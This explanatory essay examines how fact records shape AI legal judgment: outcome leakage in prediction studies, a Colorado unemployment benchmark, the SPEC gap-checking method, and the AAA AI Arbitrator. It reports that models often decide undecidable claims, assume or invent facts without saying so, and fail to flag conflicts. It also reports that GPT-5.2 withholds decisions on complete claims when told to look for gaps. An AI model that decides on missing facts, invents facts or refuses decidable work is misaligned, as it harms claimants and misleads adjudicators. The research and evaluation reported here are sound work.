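In the first four years, scores were 0.16 to 0.28 higher with the judgment facts. This advantage disappeared in 2020, and Medvedeva and colleagues could not explain why. Case length, vocabulary and the mix of countries had hardly changed.

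They also checked whether the judgment facts worked better because they were slightly longer. Cutting them to the length of the communicated cases made little difference to a simpler program's scores, so they concluded that the ruling affects how the Court writes the facts.

Leakage probably explains only part of the gap, though. A communicated case gives the applicant's side, while the judgment also draws on the state's reply, which may contain real evidence. The "no violation" group also included complaints the Court had rejected as inadmissible. The facts of those cases came from a different kind of document, and the programs may have learned to recognise it.

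### Phrases that give the verdict away

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, looked for wording that leaked the outcome. They used 33,158 claims from UK Employment Tribunal judgments. Each program received a short description of the claim and a model's summary of the facts. The summary was supposed to leave out the outcome, but at least one of two legal experts found signs of it in 25.6% of the test claims.

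The best program that could be inspected used three-word phrases, and "claimant failed to" was among those that counted heavily towards a loss. Watson and colleagues had another model pick out the phrases that seemed to reveal the outcome, and it chose 200 of the 5,000. They then retrained the program twice, once with only those phrases and once without them.

| What the program could use | Score out of 100 |
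|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 suspect phrases | 56.1 |
| All except the 200, after retraining | 61.6 |
| Two legal experts reading the same summaries | about 51 |

The suspect phrases alone were almost enough for the program to predict the outcome, but it did almost as well without them. Watson and colleagues take this as a sign that published judgments remain usable if researchers check them for leakage.

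The check was unreliable, however. On a sample of 30 phrases, the model that picked the suspect phrases agreed with a law professor only 53% of the time. One suspect phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", may be the name of a type of wage claim. Other giveaways probably stayed in the text, so the small drop after retraining doesn't show that leakage was unimportant.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well framing alone predicted the winner of US lawsuits. The score is the probability that a program ranks a random win above a random loss, so 0.5 is chance. For two groups of cases, the scores were 0.72 and 0.66 when the facts came from a judge's findings after a trial, and 0.57 and 0.54 when they came from the plaintiff's complaint early in the suit.

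So the judges' facts revealed more about the result than the plaintiffs' did, although plaintiffs have reason to slant their accounts. One explanation is that nearly all plaintiffs write as if they deserve to win, so their tone is little help in predicting who will. Cases that reach trial also differ from those a court considers at the start, which may account for part of the gap.

Spangher and colleagues also found that using a model to extract facts can create leakage. In one group, 5 of the 20 fact statements they read by hand were invented. The source court documents were forms that contained no facts, and the model had filled the gap from a template. Four of the five cases had the same outcome, so a program could have learned to predict a win from the template. Removing all such cases cut the group by 5%.

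Checking one statement at a time would miss some of these patterns. A second model, prompted to name the winner from the facts alone, eventually flagged no genuine leaks, but simple word counts across all the cases then revealed stock phrases that still indicated the outcome.

### Language models without the judge's facts

Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Fact Prediction*, used 657 Chinese civil cases to test how much language models depend on facts found by a judge. The models predicted whether the court had fully supported, partly supported or rejected each claim. They received the parties' evidence alone, that evidence plus facts a model had inferred from it, or the judge's own facts.

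| Model | Evidence only | Evidence and inferred facts | Judge's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 51.5% | 55.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8% | 52.6% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.1% | 48.1% | 49.5% |

In one case, a landlord and a tenant disagreed about when the tenant had left. The tenant's application to close the shop gave the date as 31 May, but the judge found that the tenant had not moved out before 7 July and owed rent for June. That finding leaves little to decide about the June rent. Fact-finding is meant to settle such questions, so the higher accuracy is not all due to leakage.

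Writing out the facts as a separate step recovered an average of 38.5% of the lost accuracy for the four general-purpose models in the study, but it made the results worse for two small legal models. Liu and colleagues took the descriptions of the evidence for the "evidence only" test from the published judgments, so the judge influenced that test too.

Newer Strasbourg studies still give models the Court's own facts. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of free-speech cases and the list of precedents the Court had cited in its reasons. The outcome may have shaped that list too. The model predicted 77 to 82% of 22 verdicts correctly, depending on the instructions. Always answering "violation" would have scored 77%. If the facts contained clues to the verdict, GPT-5.4 made little use of them, though with so few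 cases, a single verdict changes the score by over four points. Unlike the programs in the earlier studies, it had not been trained to find such clues from pairs of facts and verdicts.

Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, removed more of the obvious clues. Their programs predicted compensation for harm such as suffering and humiliation in 14,575 cases, without seeing the applicants' claims for money or the Court's reasoning about it. The best program's average error was about €9,900, only 10% lower than the error from always guessing the median award. Even without the passages about money, the input still came from facts the Court had written, not from documents written before the decision.

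### How a verdict gets into the facts

A writer can leak the verdict without writing a false sentence, through the choice of facts, their order, the amount of detail and the wording.

Every court has to select which facts to include. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) points out that the Strasbourg court may highlight the national authorities' failures when it finds a violation and their efforts when it finds none. An American example is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), in which an explosion at a station knocked over some scales, which hit a waiting passenger. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo, ruling against her, mentioned only "injuries for which she sues". He left out her stammer and the daughters travelling with her, which had no bearing on whether the railway owed her a duty of care but would have made readers more likely to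 sympathise with her.

The order in which facts are presented can have a similar effect. In *Miller v Jackson* (1977), a couple complained about cricket balls landing on their property. Lord Denning, who wanted the club to keep playing, opened with "In summertime village cricket is the delight of everyone." He described the ground and its seventy years of cricket before the couple's complaint.

Two Strasbourg cases about corporal punishment show the effect of factual detail. The judgment in *Tyrer v. United Kingdom* (1978) describes two policemen holding a boy of 15 while a third birched him, with pieces of the birch breaking at the first stroke. The Court found a violation. In *Costello-Roberts v. United Kingdom* (1993), a headmaster had hit a boy of seven three times through his shorts with a gym shoe, and the Court found that the punishment was not severe enough to be degrading. "The boy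 received three strokes" would be true of both cases. The details belong in the record because the rule depends on severity, but whoever decides how many to include has considerable influence over the verdict.

Loaded words are easier to spot. Medvedeva and colleagues quote the Court asking the Hungarian government in 2014 whether prisoners had suffered inhuman or degrading treatment "on account of their cramped prison conditions". "Cramped" already answers part of the question, as "insulting" did in the Wimbledon case. Giving the floor space per prisoner instead would have avoided this. The Court wrote the question long before any judgment, so early drafting alone does not keep conclusions out of the facts.

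### Frank's argument

Jerome Frank, an American lawyer who later became a federal appeals judge, argued that lawyers looked for judicial discretion in the wrong place. In *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930), he wrote that judges, like other people, usually begin with a vague conclusion and then look for premises to support it. In *Courts on Trial* (1949), he summed up the conventional view of judging as

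R × F = D,

where R is the rule, F the facts and D the decision. Most legal scholars argued about R. Frank thought the greater uncertainty was in F, because a court has no direct access to past events. It has only a judge's or jury's belief about them, based on witnesses who may be mistaken or lying. A trial judge who wants a particular result can choose which witness to believe and then apply the rule impeccably. An appeals court that did not hear the witnesses has little chance of noticing.

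If Frank is right, making a model apply the rule perfectly achieves less than it seems to, because much of the discretion moves to whoever writes the record. But he saw some value in written findings. In *United States v. Forness* (1942), he observed that a judge's strong impression of the facts often gives way when the judge tries to write it down.

Psychologists later found evidence that something like what Frank described can happen without any dishonesty. In a 1999 study, Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon had students decide a libel case about a message on an electronic bulletin board. The students had rated the disputed points beforehand, in unrelated contexts, and many had mixed views. By the time they reached a verdict, their ratings had shifted to support it, even on logically unrelated points, such as whether a bulletin board was more like a newspaper or a telephone system. The shift began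 before they had committed to a verdict.

This is called *coherence-based reasoning*, in which people adjust a mixed set of considerations until they all fit one conclusion. Simon, Snow and Read (2004) found the same with evidence in a theft case, where one strong item changed how people judged unrelated items. The participants were not judges writing up a case, so these experiments do not show how large the effect is in court. They do suggest that hiding the official verdict from an author is not enough if the author can form a private one.

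### Separating the author from the judge

The most direct remedy is to have one person or model write the record and another decide, so that the writer has no verdict to justify. The Strasbourg court partly does this by relying on national courts for most facts, although those courts had usually rejected the applicant's complaint themselves. The separation is easy with language models, because a different model can judge the record. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the judging model also received the original evidence, so it could find its own facts.

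A second remedy is to draft the record before anyone names the rule, which makes it harder to slant the record towards a result. The drafter still has to know which facts matter, so a compromise is to supply a list of factual questions. For the office chairs, these might be "What did the order page show before the agent confirmed?" and "What exactly did the company's instruction say?" Someone who knows the rule has to write the questions, and should phrase them more carefully than the one about "cramped" conditions.

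Both sides should also be able to comment on the record before the verdict, because an objection raised afterwards looks like a complaint about losing. The Strasbourg court sends the communicated case to the government partly to allow such comments. A party is the most likely to notice if the record describes the other side's efforts at length and its own in half a sentence.

Those who use a model to write the record can also run the test that no court can run on itself. They give the model the same evidence twice, telling it once that the judge found a breach and once that the judge found none. A separate judge, who knows neither, then decides on both records. Without harmful leakage,

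P(breach | F(E, breach), R) = P(breach | F(E, no breach), R).

Like the earlier tests, this one takes many runs. If the judge finds a breach more often on the first record, the author has conveyed the planted verdict through the facts, even if every sentence passes a fidelity audit.

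## Colorado unemployment claims: what a model does when the record is silent

A record can lack a fact needed to apply the rule even when its author has no verdict to defend. Parties who stipulate the facts may not think to include it, and a writer who works from a list of questions may have a list that omits the relevant one. The judge has to detect the gap before it can do anything about it.

In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can tell when they have too little information to decide a case. They worked with the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment, which decides claims for unemployment insurance, a temporary income for people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. A wrong refusal leaves someone without money, and after a wrong approval the state may demand the money back. Michigan's automated system falsely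 accused more than 20,000 people of fraud, and Afane and colleagues blame its designers for not building it to detect when it had too little information.

### Claims with facts removed

The benchmark has 250 questions, based on Colorado law and the department's internal guide for adjudicators, the officials who decide claims. The claimant is clearly eligible in some cases and clearly ineligible in others. For the remaining 56%, Afane and colleagues removed one to four critical facts from a complete case, so that the right answer is "inconclusive". One complete case concerns a worker dismissed for using a controlled substance at work, and the law sets five requirements for deciding it. The incomplete version covers only four of them.

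The test covered four AI systems, including NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about uploaded documents. All four received the relevant law and guidance with every question.

| System | Complete cases | Cases with missing facts | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 42% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 30% | 54% |

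The systems averaged 15% on the cases with missing facts because they usually gave a decision anyway. A program that answered "inconclusive" to every question would have scored 56% overall, more than any of the systems. The systems missed small gaps most often. GPT-5.2 identified 70% of the cases that lacked four facts, but Claude and NotebookLM identified only 7% of those that lacked one.

None of the incomplete cases contained a disqualifying fact, but Claude declared the claimant ineligible in 68% of them, in effect counting the missing information against the claimant.

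The prompt encouraged this by asking for a "clear determination" in one paragraph without mentioning that a case might be undecidable. The 15% therefore measures what models do when asked to decide, not whether they can notice that facts are missing. But most people who bring a dispute to a model will also ask only for a decision. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), which discusses people without lawyers, cites an experiment in which models assumed values for omitted facts without saying so 41.1% of the time.

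*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) notes that models are often right without sufficient context because they answer from memory. In a dispute on a closed record, this is a fault even when the answer is correct, since neither party had a chance to contest the information the model used.

### From a rule to a list of gaps

Afane and colleagues' remedy, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), makes the model look for gaps in the record before it decides. It uses three *agents*, meaning separate calls to the same model with different instructions.

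1. A search step retrieves the passages of law and guidance that apply, word for word.
2. The first agent turns them into a checklist of legal requirements, factors to consider and principles from earlier cases.
3. The second agent compares each item with the stated facts. It marks the item as satisfied and quotes the supporting passage, or marks it as unaddressed. It then decides whether each unaddressed item is critical or irrelevant to the claim.
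4. The third agent reviews this work and can overturn it.
5. If no critical gap remains, SPEC decides the claim. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive" and lists the missing information.

The agents accept a stated fact as true unless another stated fact contradicts it. If the claimant and the employer disagree about something that decides the case, that counts as a gap. The agents may not treat silence as proof that something did not happen.

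With R as the set of requirements derived from the rule and F as the stated facts, Afane and colleagues define the gap set as

G = {r ∈ R : r is not satisfied by F}.

Read literally, this includes too much. If the law requires the claimant to have objected to a pay cut and the record shows that the claimant accepted it, the requirement is not satisfied, but nothing is missing. The claimant simply loses. SPEC avoids the problem in practice by marking an item as unaddressed only when the information is absent or incomplete. A more exact definition would be

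G = {r ∈ R : F establishes neither r nor not-r}.

A gap r is critical if filling it could change the verdict:

J(F + r, R) ≠ J(F + not-r, R).

If the record has several gaps, this has to hold for at least one way of filling the others. In the dispute over the office chairs, the missing information about what the order page showed is a critical gap only if the limit includes delivery. The judge may therefore have to interpret the rule before it can check whether the record is complete.

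### A pay cut from 35 to 25 dollars

In one of the paper's cases, an employer permanently cut a worker's hourly pay from $35 to $25, citing budget constraints. The worker quit within a week after the cut took effect. The job usually paid $32 to $38 an hour in that area.

To receive benefits, the worker must have objected to the cut and not accepted the new terms, and the cut must have been "unreasonable". The guide lists several factors for judging whether a cut was unreasonable. Working through the claim by hand gives the following checklist.

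| Item | What the claim contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The worker objected and did not accept the new terms | The worker quit within a week | Suggested but not stated |
| Size of the cut | 29%, to $7 below the bottom of the local range | Known |
| Employer's finances and economic conditions | "Budget constraints" | Partly known |
| Whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only this worker's | Nothing | Missing |
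| Whether similar workers accepted the cut | Nothing | Missing |

The size of the cut favours the worker, but a company that cut everyone's pay to survive has a better argument than one that singled out one employee. SPEC's instructions treat a missing factor as a gap if the law requires the adjudicator to consider it. So G contains "the cut was unreasonable", the answer is "inconclusive", and the adjudicator should ask about the other workers.

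Whether the worker objected is harder to decide. SPEC's third agent may accept a fact that reasonably follows from the stated ones, and quitting within a week looks like a refusal. A stricter reviewer would ask whether the worker had complained first.

The checklist can be incomplete too. According to vLex's *Entitlement to Unemployment Insurance Benefits*, a chapter on Colorado law, the state considers whether the employer cut the pay of all similar workers but "is not limited to considering" that. The Colorado Court of Appeals (1986) held one pay cut unreasonable because the employer had never told the worker that her performance was unsatisfactory. Someone who followed only the table above would not have asked whether the employer had told her. Nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter under an open standard such as "unreasonable", so an empty G means only that the record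 covers the listed items.

### Models that refuse too often

SPEC, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right on 89% of the complete cases and 89% of the incomplete ones. Afane and colleagues compared it with simpler remedies, including detailed instructions to check each requirement and answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing.

| Method | Complete cases | Cases with missing facts |
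|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with detailed instructions | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 with detailed instructions | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 with detailed instructions | 68% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 exploring several lines of reasoning and looking for gaps | 53% | 96% |
| SPEC with its three agents merged into one | 83% | 75% |
| SPEC | 89% | 89% |

The instructions led GPT-5.2 to identify most gaps, but also to withhold decisions on claims that contained every necessary fact. Its accuracy on these complete claims fell from 85% to 68%. People who filed such claims would face more questions and a longer wait.

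SPEC's results depended on the division of work between agents and on the underlying model. It recognised only 70% of the incomplete cases when the agent that checked the facts also reviewed its own work. It tended to decide cases when it ran on Gemini 3 and to withhold a decision when it ran on GPT-5.2.

The benchmark is easier than real work in one respect, because Afane and colleagues removed facts cleanly. Real claimants give vague or contradictory accounts, and people may disagree about whether a fact is relevant.

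Afane and colleagues expect SPEC's advantage to be even larger in practice, because adjudicators wanted more information in 87% of claims in another Colorado study, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026). But that study sampled only cases that began with a worker quitting, and an adjudicator may ask a question without strictly needing the answer. If 87% of claims really were undecidable, a system that never decided anything would score 87%, so anyone testing a judge should report results for decidable and undecidable claims separately.

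### Gaps that look like facts

A statement in a record can also hide a gap. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) studied this with the internet's numbered technical standards, which newer ones sometimes replace. Four model judges had to check whether an answer cited a standard that was still in force on a given date.

The judges received the title, date and abstract of both the cited standard and a newer one. In most conditions they also received one line from a record of replacements. Shah and colleagues deleted half of the 48 replacements from this record, so it listed 24 replaced standards as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

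| Judge | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, although the evidence was the same. In 75 of the 77 misses under the "in force" line, the judge raised no objection. The line "No replacement recorded" was true but helped little.

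With the warning, three judges recovered most of the catches they had lost, but wrong objections also returned. Forty-eight of the test answers cited standards that a newer one had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to none of these with the "in force" line and to eight with the warning, as many as when it had only the texts. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing one against the other.

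The two-step scheme tells a judge to follow the record, so whoever writes the record has to state what is missing from it. Writing "Nobody checked whether the order page showed the charge" is safer than leaving the point out, and much safer than writing "the page showed no charge".

Judges often fail to report a problem even when they are given a way to do so. When Shah and colleagues let them report a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 14 of the 24 errors, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none. In an earlier study of Indian rooftop-solar rules, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma could answer that they were unable to confirm whether a rule was in force, but neither did so for any of the 42 faulty answers it reviewed. SPEC may work better because its agents have to go through every requirement, whereas these judges could ignore the option.

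### Errors in the answer key

The solar study also shows that test writers can miss things. With help from an AI assistant, Shah and colleagues generated applications for solar installations and an answer key that usually checked one rule per case. People who checked 60 cases against the source documents reached a different outcome in 18. They judged 23 of 40 sampled "correct" answers (57%) to be correct.

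In one case the answer key listed an application as approved because it met a rule on transformer capacity, but the reviewers rejected it under a clause in a later regulation. Shah and colleagues dropped the 18 cases and did not rely on the solar study for their main findings. The reviewers' corrections may also be wrong, because the reviewers were not lawyers and two of them agreed on the decision only 80% of the time when they judged the same cases.

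The Colorado benchmark could contain similar errors. If a supposedly complete claim lacks a fact required by a provision that the claim's writers overlooked, a model that correctly answers "inconclusive" is marked wrong. Some of GPT-5.2's apparent overcaution might come from such errors. Adjudicators who did not help write the claims could check this by searching the "complete" ones for missing facts.

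### Reopen the record, apply a default or decline to decide

A judge that finds a critical gap in the record needs instructions for what happens next. Someone can reopen the record, or the judge can apply a burden of proof or return no verdict.

Colorado's adjudicators routinely reopen the record by sending questions to the claimant, the employer or both, and this can take weeks. Magesh and colleagues gave eight adjudicators an AI tool that suggested topics and drafted questions, and tested it on past claims. The average questionnaire grew from 3.8 to 4.3 questions, but the tool did not detectably save drafting time or improve quality overall. But two adjudicators who said the tool often found topics they would have missed wrote better questionnaires with it.

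Reopening the record makes sense when someone can still supply the missing fact with reasonable effort, as in benefit claims, or in the chair order if the seller has kept its server log. Both parties should see the new evidence and be able to answer it before the record closes again. Asking them to confirm the record before it first closes would prevent some of the delays that reopening causes.

A *burden of proof* determines which party loses on a fact that nobody has established. In *In re B (Children)* (2008), Lord Hoffmann explained that the law "operates a binary system in which the only values are 0 and 1". A court cannot find that something might have happened. If the party with the burden fails to prove a fact, the court treats it as not having happened. So if one party relies on a missing fact x and has the burden of proving it, the judge returns

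J(F + not-x, R).

This is only a default, because x may well be true. It also counts the record's silence against one side, which SPEC's agents are not allowed to do. But the parties know the rule beforehand and can gather evidence accordingly, which is not the case with Claude's unexplained refusals.

The House of Lords' *Kerr v Department for Social Development (Northern Ireland)* (2004) suggests trying to find the fact before turning to the burden of proof. Thomas Kerr took responsibility for his brother's funeral in 1999 and claimed a state payment towards it. The rules excluded him if another relative had been equally close to the dead man and was not receiving certain benefits. The family had been estranged for more than 20 years, and Kerr did not know whether his surviving brother and sister received those benefits. A tribunal held that he had to prove that they did and rejected his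 claim.

The Lords decided that the department had to pay. Baroness Hale, in the leading speech, said the first question was whether each side had done what it reasonably could to find out the facts. The department could have looked up the brother and sister in its own records if it had their dates of birth, but it had never asked Kerr for them. If both sides had done everything possible, the outcome would have depended on the wording of the rule. The claimant loses if the unknown fact concerns a condition for payment, and the department loses if it concerns an exception. The clause about other relatives was an exception, so the department lost on that ground as well.

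A burden of proof suits disputes between two parties over money or a contract that must be resolved even if the evidence is gone. For the chairs, the company's rules could say that whoever wants to undo an order must prove that it broke the limit. If the log no longer exists and the gap is critical, the order stands. The burden has to be part of R before the dispute begins, because otherwise the model decides who loses and may favor whoever is asking.

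Returning no verdict suits advice and preliminary screening, where a person can take over. It also suits accusations for which a false finding would do more harm than an open question. But an unemployed worker has no benefits while a claim is "inconclusive", and the seller in the chair dispute keeps the 515 dollars until the case is decided. A judge that declines to decide should therefore name the missing fact and who could supply it, and the scheme should set a date after which the burden of proof applies.

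## An AI arbitrator asks both parties to confirm its summary

A party to a dispute usually knows better than any outsider what a summary of its case has left out, so showing both parties the summary before anyone decides is an easy way to find gaps. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation, built this step into a service called the AI Arbitrator. In *arbitration*, the parties agree to accept the decision of a neutral person, the arbitrator, instead of going to court. Courts can enforce this decision, which is called an *award*.

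The service opened on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone. Feiner's Verge article *All rise for JudgeGPT* reports that the system runs on OpenAI's models. According to *International Arbitration* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin, the association developed the system with an AI unit of the consultancy McKinsey and trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards.

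### From filing to signature

Under the American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February, the claimant files a short overview of the dispute online and pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fee and the arbitrator's pay. The respondent has ten business days to agree to the process and may pay another $2,500 to bring a counterclaim. If the respondent refuses, the claimant gets a refund, and the case goes to traditional arbitration if the parties had already agreed to use the AAA.

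The claimant then has ten business days to submit its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The respondent has ten to answer, and the claimant has ten to reply. The system and the human arbitrator may consider only these submissions.

The rest of the procedure, as the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page and the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describe it, runs as follows:

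1. The system extracts the claims from each submission and describes the exhibits and legal authorities. The party that filed them can edit the descriptions.
2. The system produces a checklist for conflicts of interest and picks a human arbitrator from the association's roster. If a party objects, for instance because of bias, the association replaces the arbitrator.
3. The system writes a case summary with each side's claims and positions, the main issues and a timeline. Both parties can comment on it.
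4. The arbitrator reads the summary and the comments, and confirms or edits the issues.
5. The system analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can comment on the analysis.
6. The system drafts an award with brief reasons.
7. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft, then signs the award.

The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. The parties see the summaries and the signed award, but not the analysis of the issues or the draft.

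The American Arbitration Association's original *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) had the system draft the award once the submission period ended. Under the February version, the system waits until the parties have had a chance to comment, so their corrections can now influence both the draft and the arbitrator's edits to it.

### What the parties confirm

The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes the parties confirming that the AI "correctly summarized their claims and submissions". The law firm Gowling WLG likewise says they confirm that the system has correctly understood the case they presented. Under both descriptions, a party can confirm the summary without agreeing that the other side's facts, or even the summarised facts, are true.

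In the dispute over the office chairs, the parties could confirm these two sentences:

- The buyer contends that the delivery charge appeared only after its agent confirmed the order.
- The seller contends that the order page listed the charge before the agent confirmed.

Both sentences can be accurate summaries, so the confirmation, unlike a binding stipulation, does not settle when the charge appeared.

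A confirmed summary is therefore a neutral restatement that the party itself has checked for faithfulness. It is not a record in the sense used so far, because no step settles the disputed facts before the system applies the law. The system weighs the evidence and applies the law in a single analysis, which the arbitrator reviews as a whole and the parties never see. In October 2025 the association said the service was unsuitable for cases with complex factual issues, which should limit the problem.

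The timeline needs particular care because it combines events from both parties' filings. An entry such as "12 May: seller discloses delivery charge" presents the seller's contention as a fact. The rules don't state whether an arbitrator may treat an entry as undisputed when nobody has commented on it.

If parties can edit the descriptions of their own exhibits, they may slant them. A contractor could change "photograph of the roof" to "photograph showing that the roof was finished". The party that filed an exhibit has a strong reason to correct a description that hurts its case, but little reason to correct one that exaggerates what the exhibit proves. The arbitrator has to look at the photograph to tell whether the new description is accurate.

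Bridget McCormack, then the association's president, told Feiner that parties also like how the tool makes them feel heard, a benefit she had underappreciated at first. Feiner also describes a 2022 study in which people considered a hypothetical AI judge fairer if they could speak before it. These are good reasons to ask parties to comment on the summary, but they can feel heard even if their comments have no effect on the award.

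### Comments the arbitrator can ignore

Parties can edit the first set of summaries, but they can't edit the case summary and can only send the arbitrator comments on it. The rules don't require the arbitrator to adopt a comment or explain why they rejected it, and they don't require the system to correct the summary. The association or the arbitrator decides anything the rules don't cover.

Suppose the summary treats the seller's server log as proof that the buyer's agent saw the delivery charge. The buyer comments that the log records only what the server sent. If the arbitrator ignores the comment, the buyer will not find out until the award arrives, and perhaps not even then, because the award gives only brief reasons. By then the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. English magistrates can also reject comments on a draft case stated, but the High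 Court can send the case back to them for amendment.

Comments are also a poor way to add missing evidence, because the arbitrator may consider only what the submissions contain. A party can point out that the summary overlooked page 40 of an exhibit, but if it forgot to upload an invoice, it is probably too late to add it at this stage.

Having both parties review the case summary helps catch errors, because an error that helps one party usually hurts the other, who then has a reason to report it. This protection is weakest when the party harmed has no lawyer. A large contractor's lawyers may compare the summary with the file line by line, while a small builder may skim it and click to confirm. If the builder misses the deadline for comments, the arbitrator still has to issue the award within five business days.

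The American Arbitration Association addresses errors by making the human arbitrator "ultimately responsible for detecting and correcting any deficiencies". *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, which the association published in June 2026, presents the parties' comments as a way to give the arbitrator a clearer record. The comments probably do this if the arbitrator reads them against the original documents. The parties could check whether the arbitrator did so if the award had to list every rejected correction with a one-line reason.

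### Reading the draft before the file

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) warns that a first draft tends to set the tone and substance of the final version, which may limit how far the arbitrator departs from the system's analysis. Gorer's *AI Arbitration* (2026) raises a related problem, *automation bias*, in which people accept a machine's recommendation even when it contains errors. Arbitrators could then end up reviewing a machine's output instead of judging independently.

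The case summary could have this effect before the draft award exists. According to Feiner, the arbitrator receives neatly packaged summaries, whereas an arbitrator in a traditional case might start by reading hundreds of pages. Much of the expected saving presumably comes from this difference. An arbitrator who checks the summary against all the documents loses much of the time the summary was meant to save, and the fixed fee and five-day deadline both discourage checking so thoroughly.

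The association replies that the arbitrator can change anything before signing and has training in reviewing the system's output. It also involves the arbitrator before the system analyses the issues, so the arbitrator can correct a badly framed issue before the draft relies on it. But Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* points out that the association had published no firm guidance on how closely the arbitrator must review the submissions and the draft.

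*The AI Arbitrator*, an essay on the American Arbitration Association's website, addresses the objection that arbitrators will rubber-stamp the draft. Its author prefers to believe that they will be "extra vigilant" because they know they are part of an important experiment. That may be true in the first few cases, but the motive will fade once the service becomes routine.

The association also told Feiner that human arbitrators are about as likely to disagree with the system as with one another. The article gives no figures, and the comparison means little unless the arbitrators decided before seeing the system's draft, because anchoring on the draft could have produced the agreement.

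A direct test would give arbitrators the same submissions S with one of two drafts, one for the claimant and one for the respondent. If the draft had no influence on the outcome, then

P(claimant wins | S, draft for claimant) = P(claimant wins | S, draft for respondent).

In a second test, the association would delete an important fact from the case summary and count how many arbitrators restore it from the file. Running this test with and without the parties' comments would show how much their review helps. The association could run both tests on old cases, without putting any live dispute at risk.

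### Cases and savings by late 2026

Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm's report, found that the service had not yet issued an award as of March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, reported the same month that many lawyers were reluctant to be the first to try it. In early December the association's page for the service still did not give the number of cases or awards, so it is unclear whether the service has issued any awards since March.

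The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitration Explained*, dated 17 July 2026, described the service as available only for construction disputes, but by early December the association was also offering it for commercial ones. Disputes still have to involve two parties and rely on documents alone. The chairs dispute might now qualify, although the filing fee is almost five times the disputed bill.

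Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the system's summaries or draft awards. In *From Skeptic to Steward*, Pipkin describes how he and other construction lawyers tested its output during 2025 and saw the developers act on their feedback week after week. His account is useful evidence that experienced people examined the system, but it contains no error rates. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it more, but that does not show whether this system is trustworthy.

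The association advertises cost savings of 35 to 45% and resolution 20 to 25% faster than in traditional cases. These figures are best read as its own expectations. Three weeks before the launch, it was already claiming savings of 20 to 25% in time and at least 35% in cost, based on "early testing". It now attributes the figures to "early results", without saying how many cases they come from.

The projected times are hard to reconcile with these percentages. The association told Akin that a typical case would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. Going from 60 days to 30 is a 50% reduction, and going from 75 to 45 is a 40% reduction, about twice what was advertised. The deadlines in the rules also allow much more time than the projection. If each party uses its full ten days for every step and the arbitrator all five, a case without a counterclaim takes 45 business days, or about 63 calendar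 days, plus the time for the parties' comments. Parties would have to file early to meet the projection, unless the association starts counting later.

No other major arbitration institution seems to run a comparable service. Mondaq compared the AAA with the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators and the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce and found that only the AAA had launched such a process, while the other two had issued guidance on using AI. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that JAMS, a US competitor, offered AI transcription but no system for drafting awards. *ICC AI Protocol Seeks To Preserve Arbitrators' Authority* (Bolado, 2026) reports that the International Chamber of Commerce is preparing a protocol that would leave the decision with the arbitrator.

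The association has also announced a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same system to predict an outcome from one party's submission alone. The prediction is not binding, but it is made without the other side's facts or comments. If the simulator lets a party try several versions of its story, the party could use it for prompt shopping before the arbitration.

### Asking a court to set the award aside

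A party who thinks the award rests on a bad summary will find it hard to challenge the award in an American court. David Horton, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, explains that federal law lets courts overturn an award only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. Courts generally cannot examine the reasoning, and Horton doubts that even an invented citation would be enough on its own. Confirming the summary would probably weaken a party's challenge further, because the other side could argue that the party had approved the text it now complains about.

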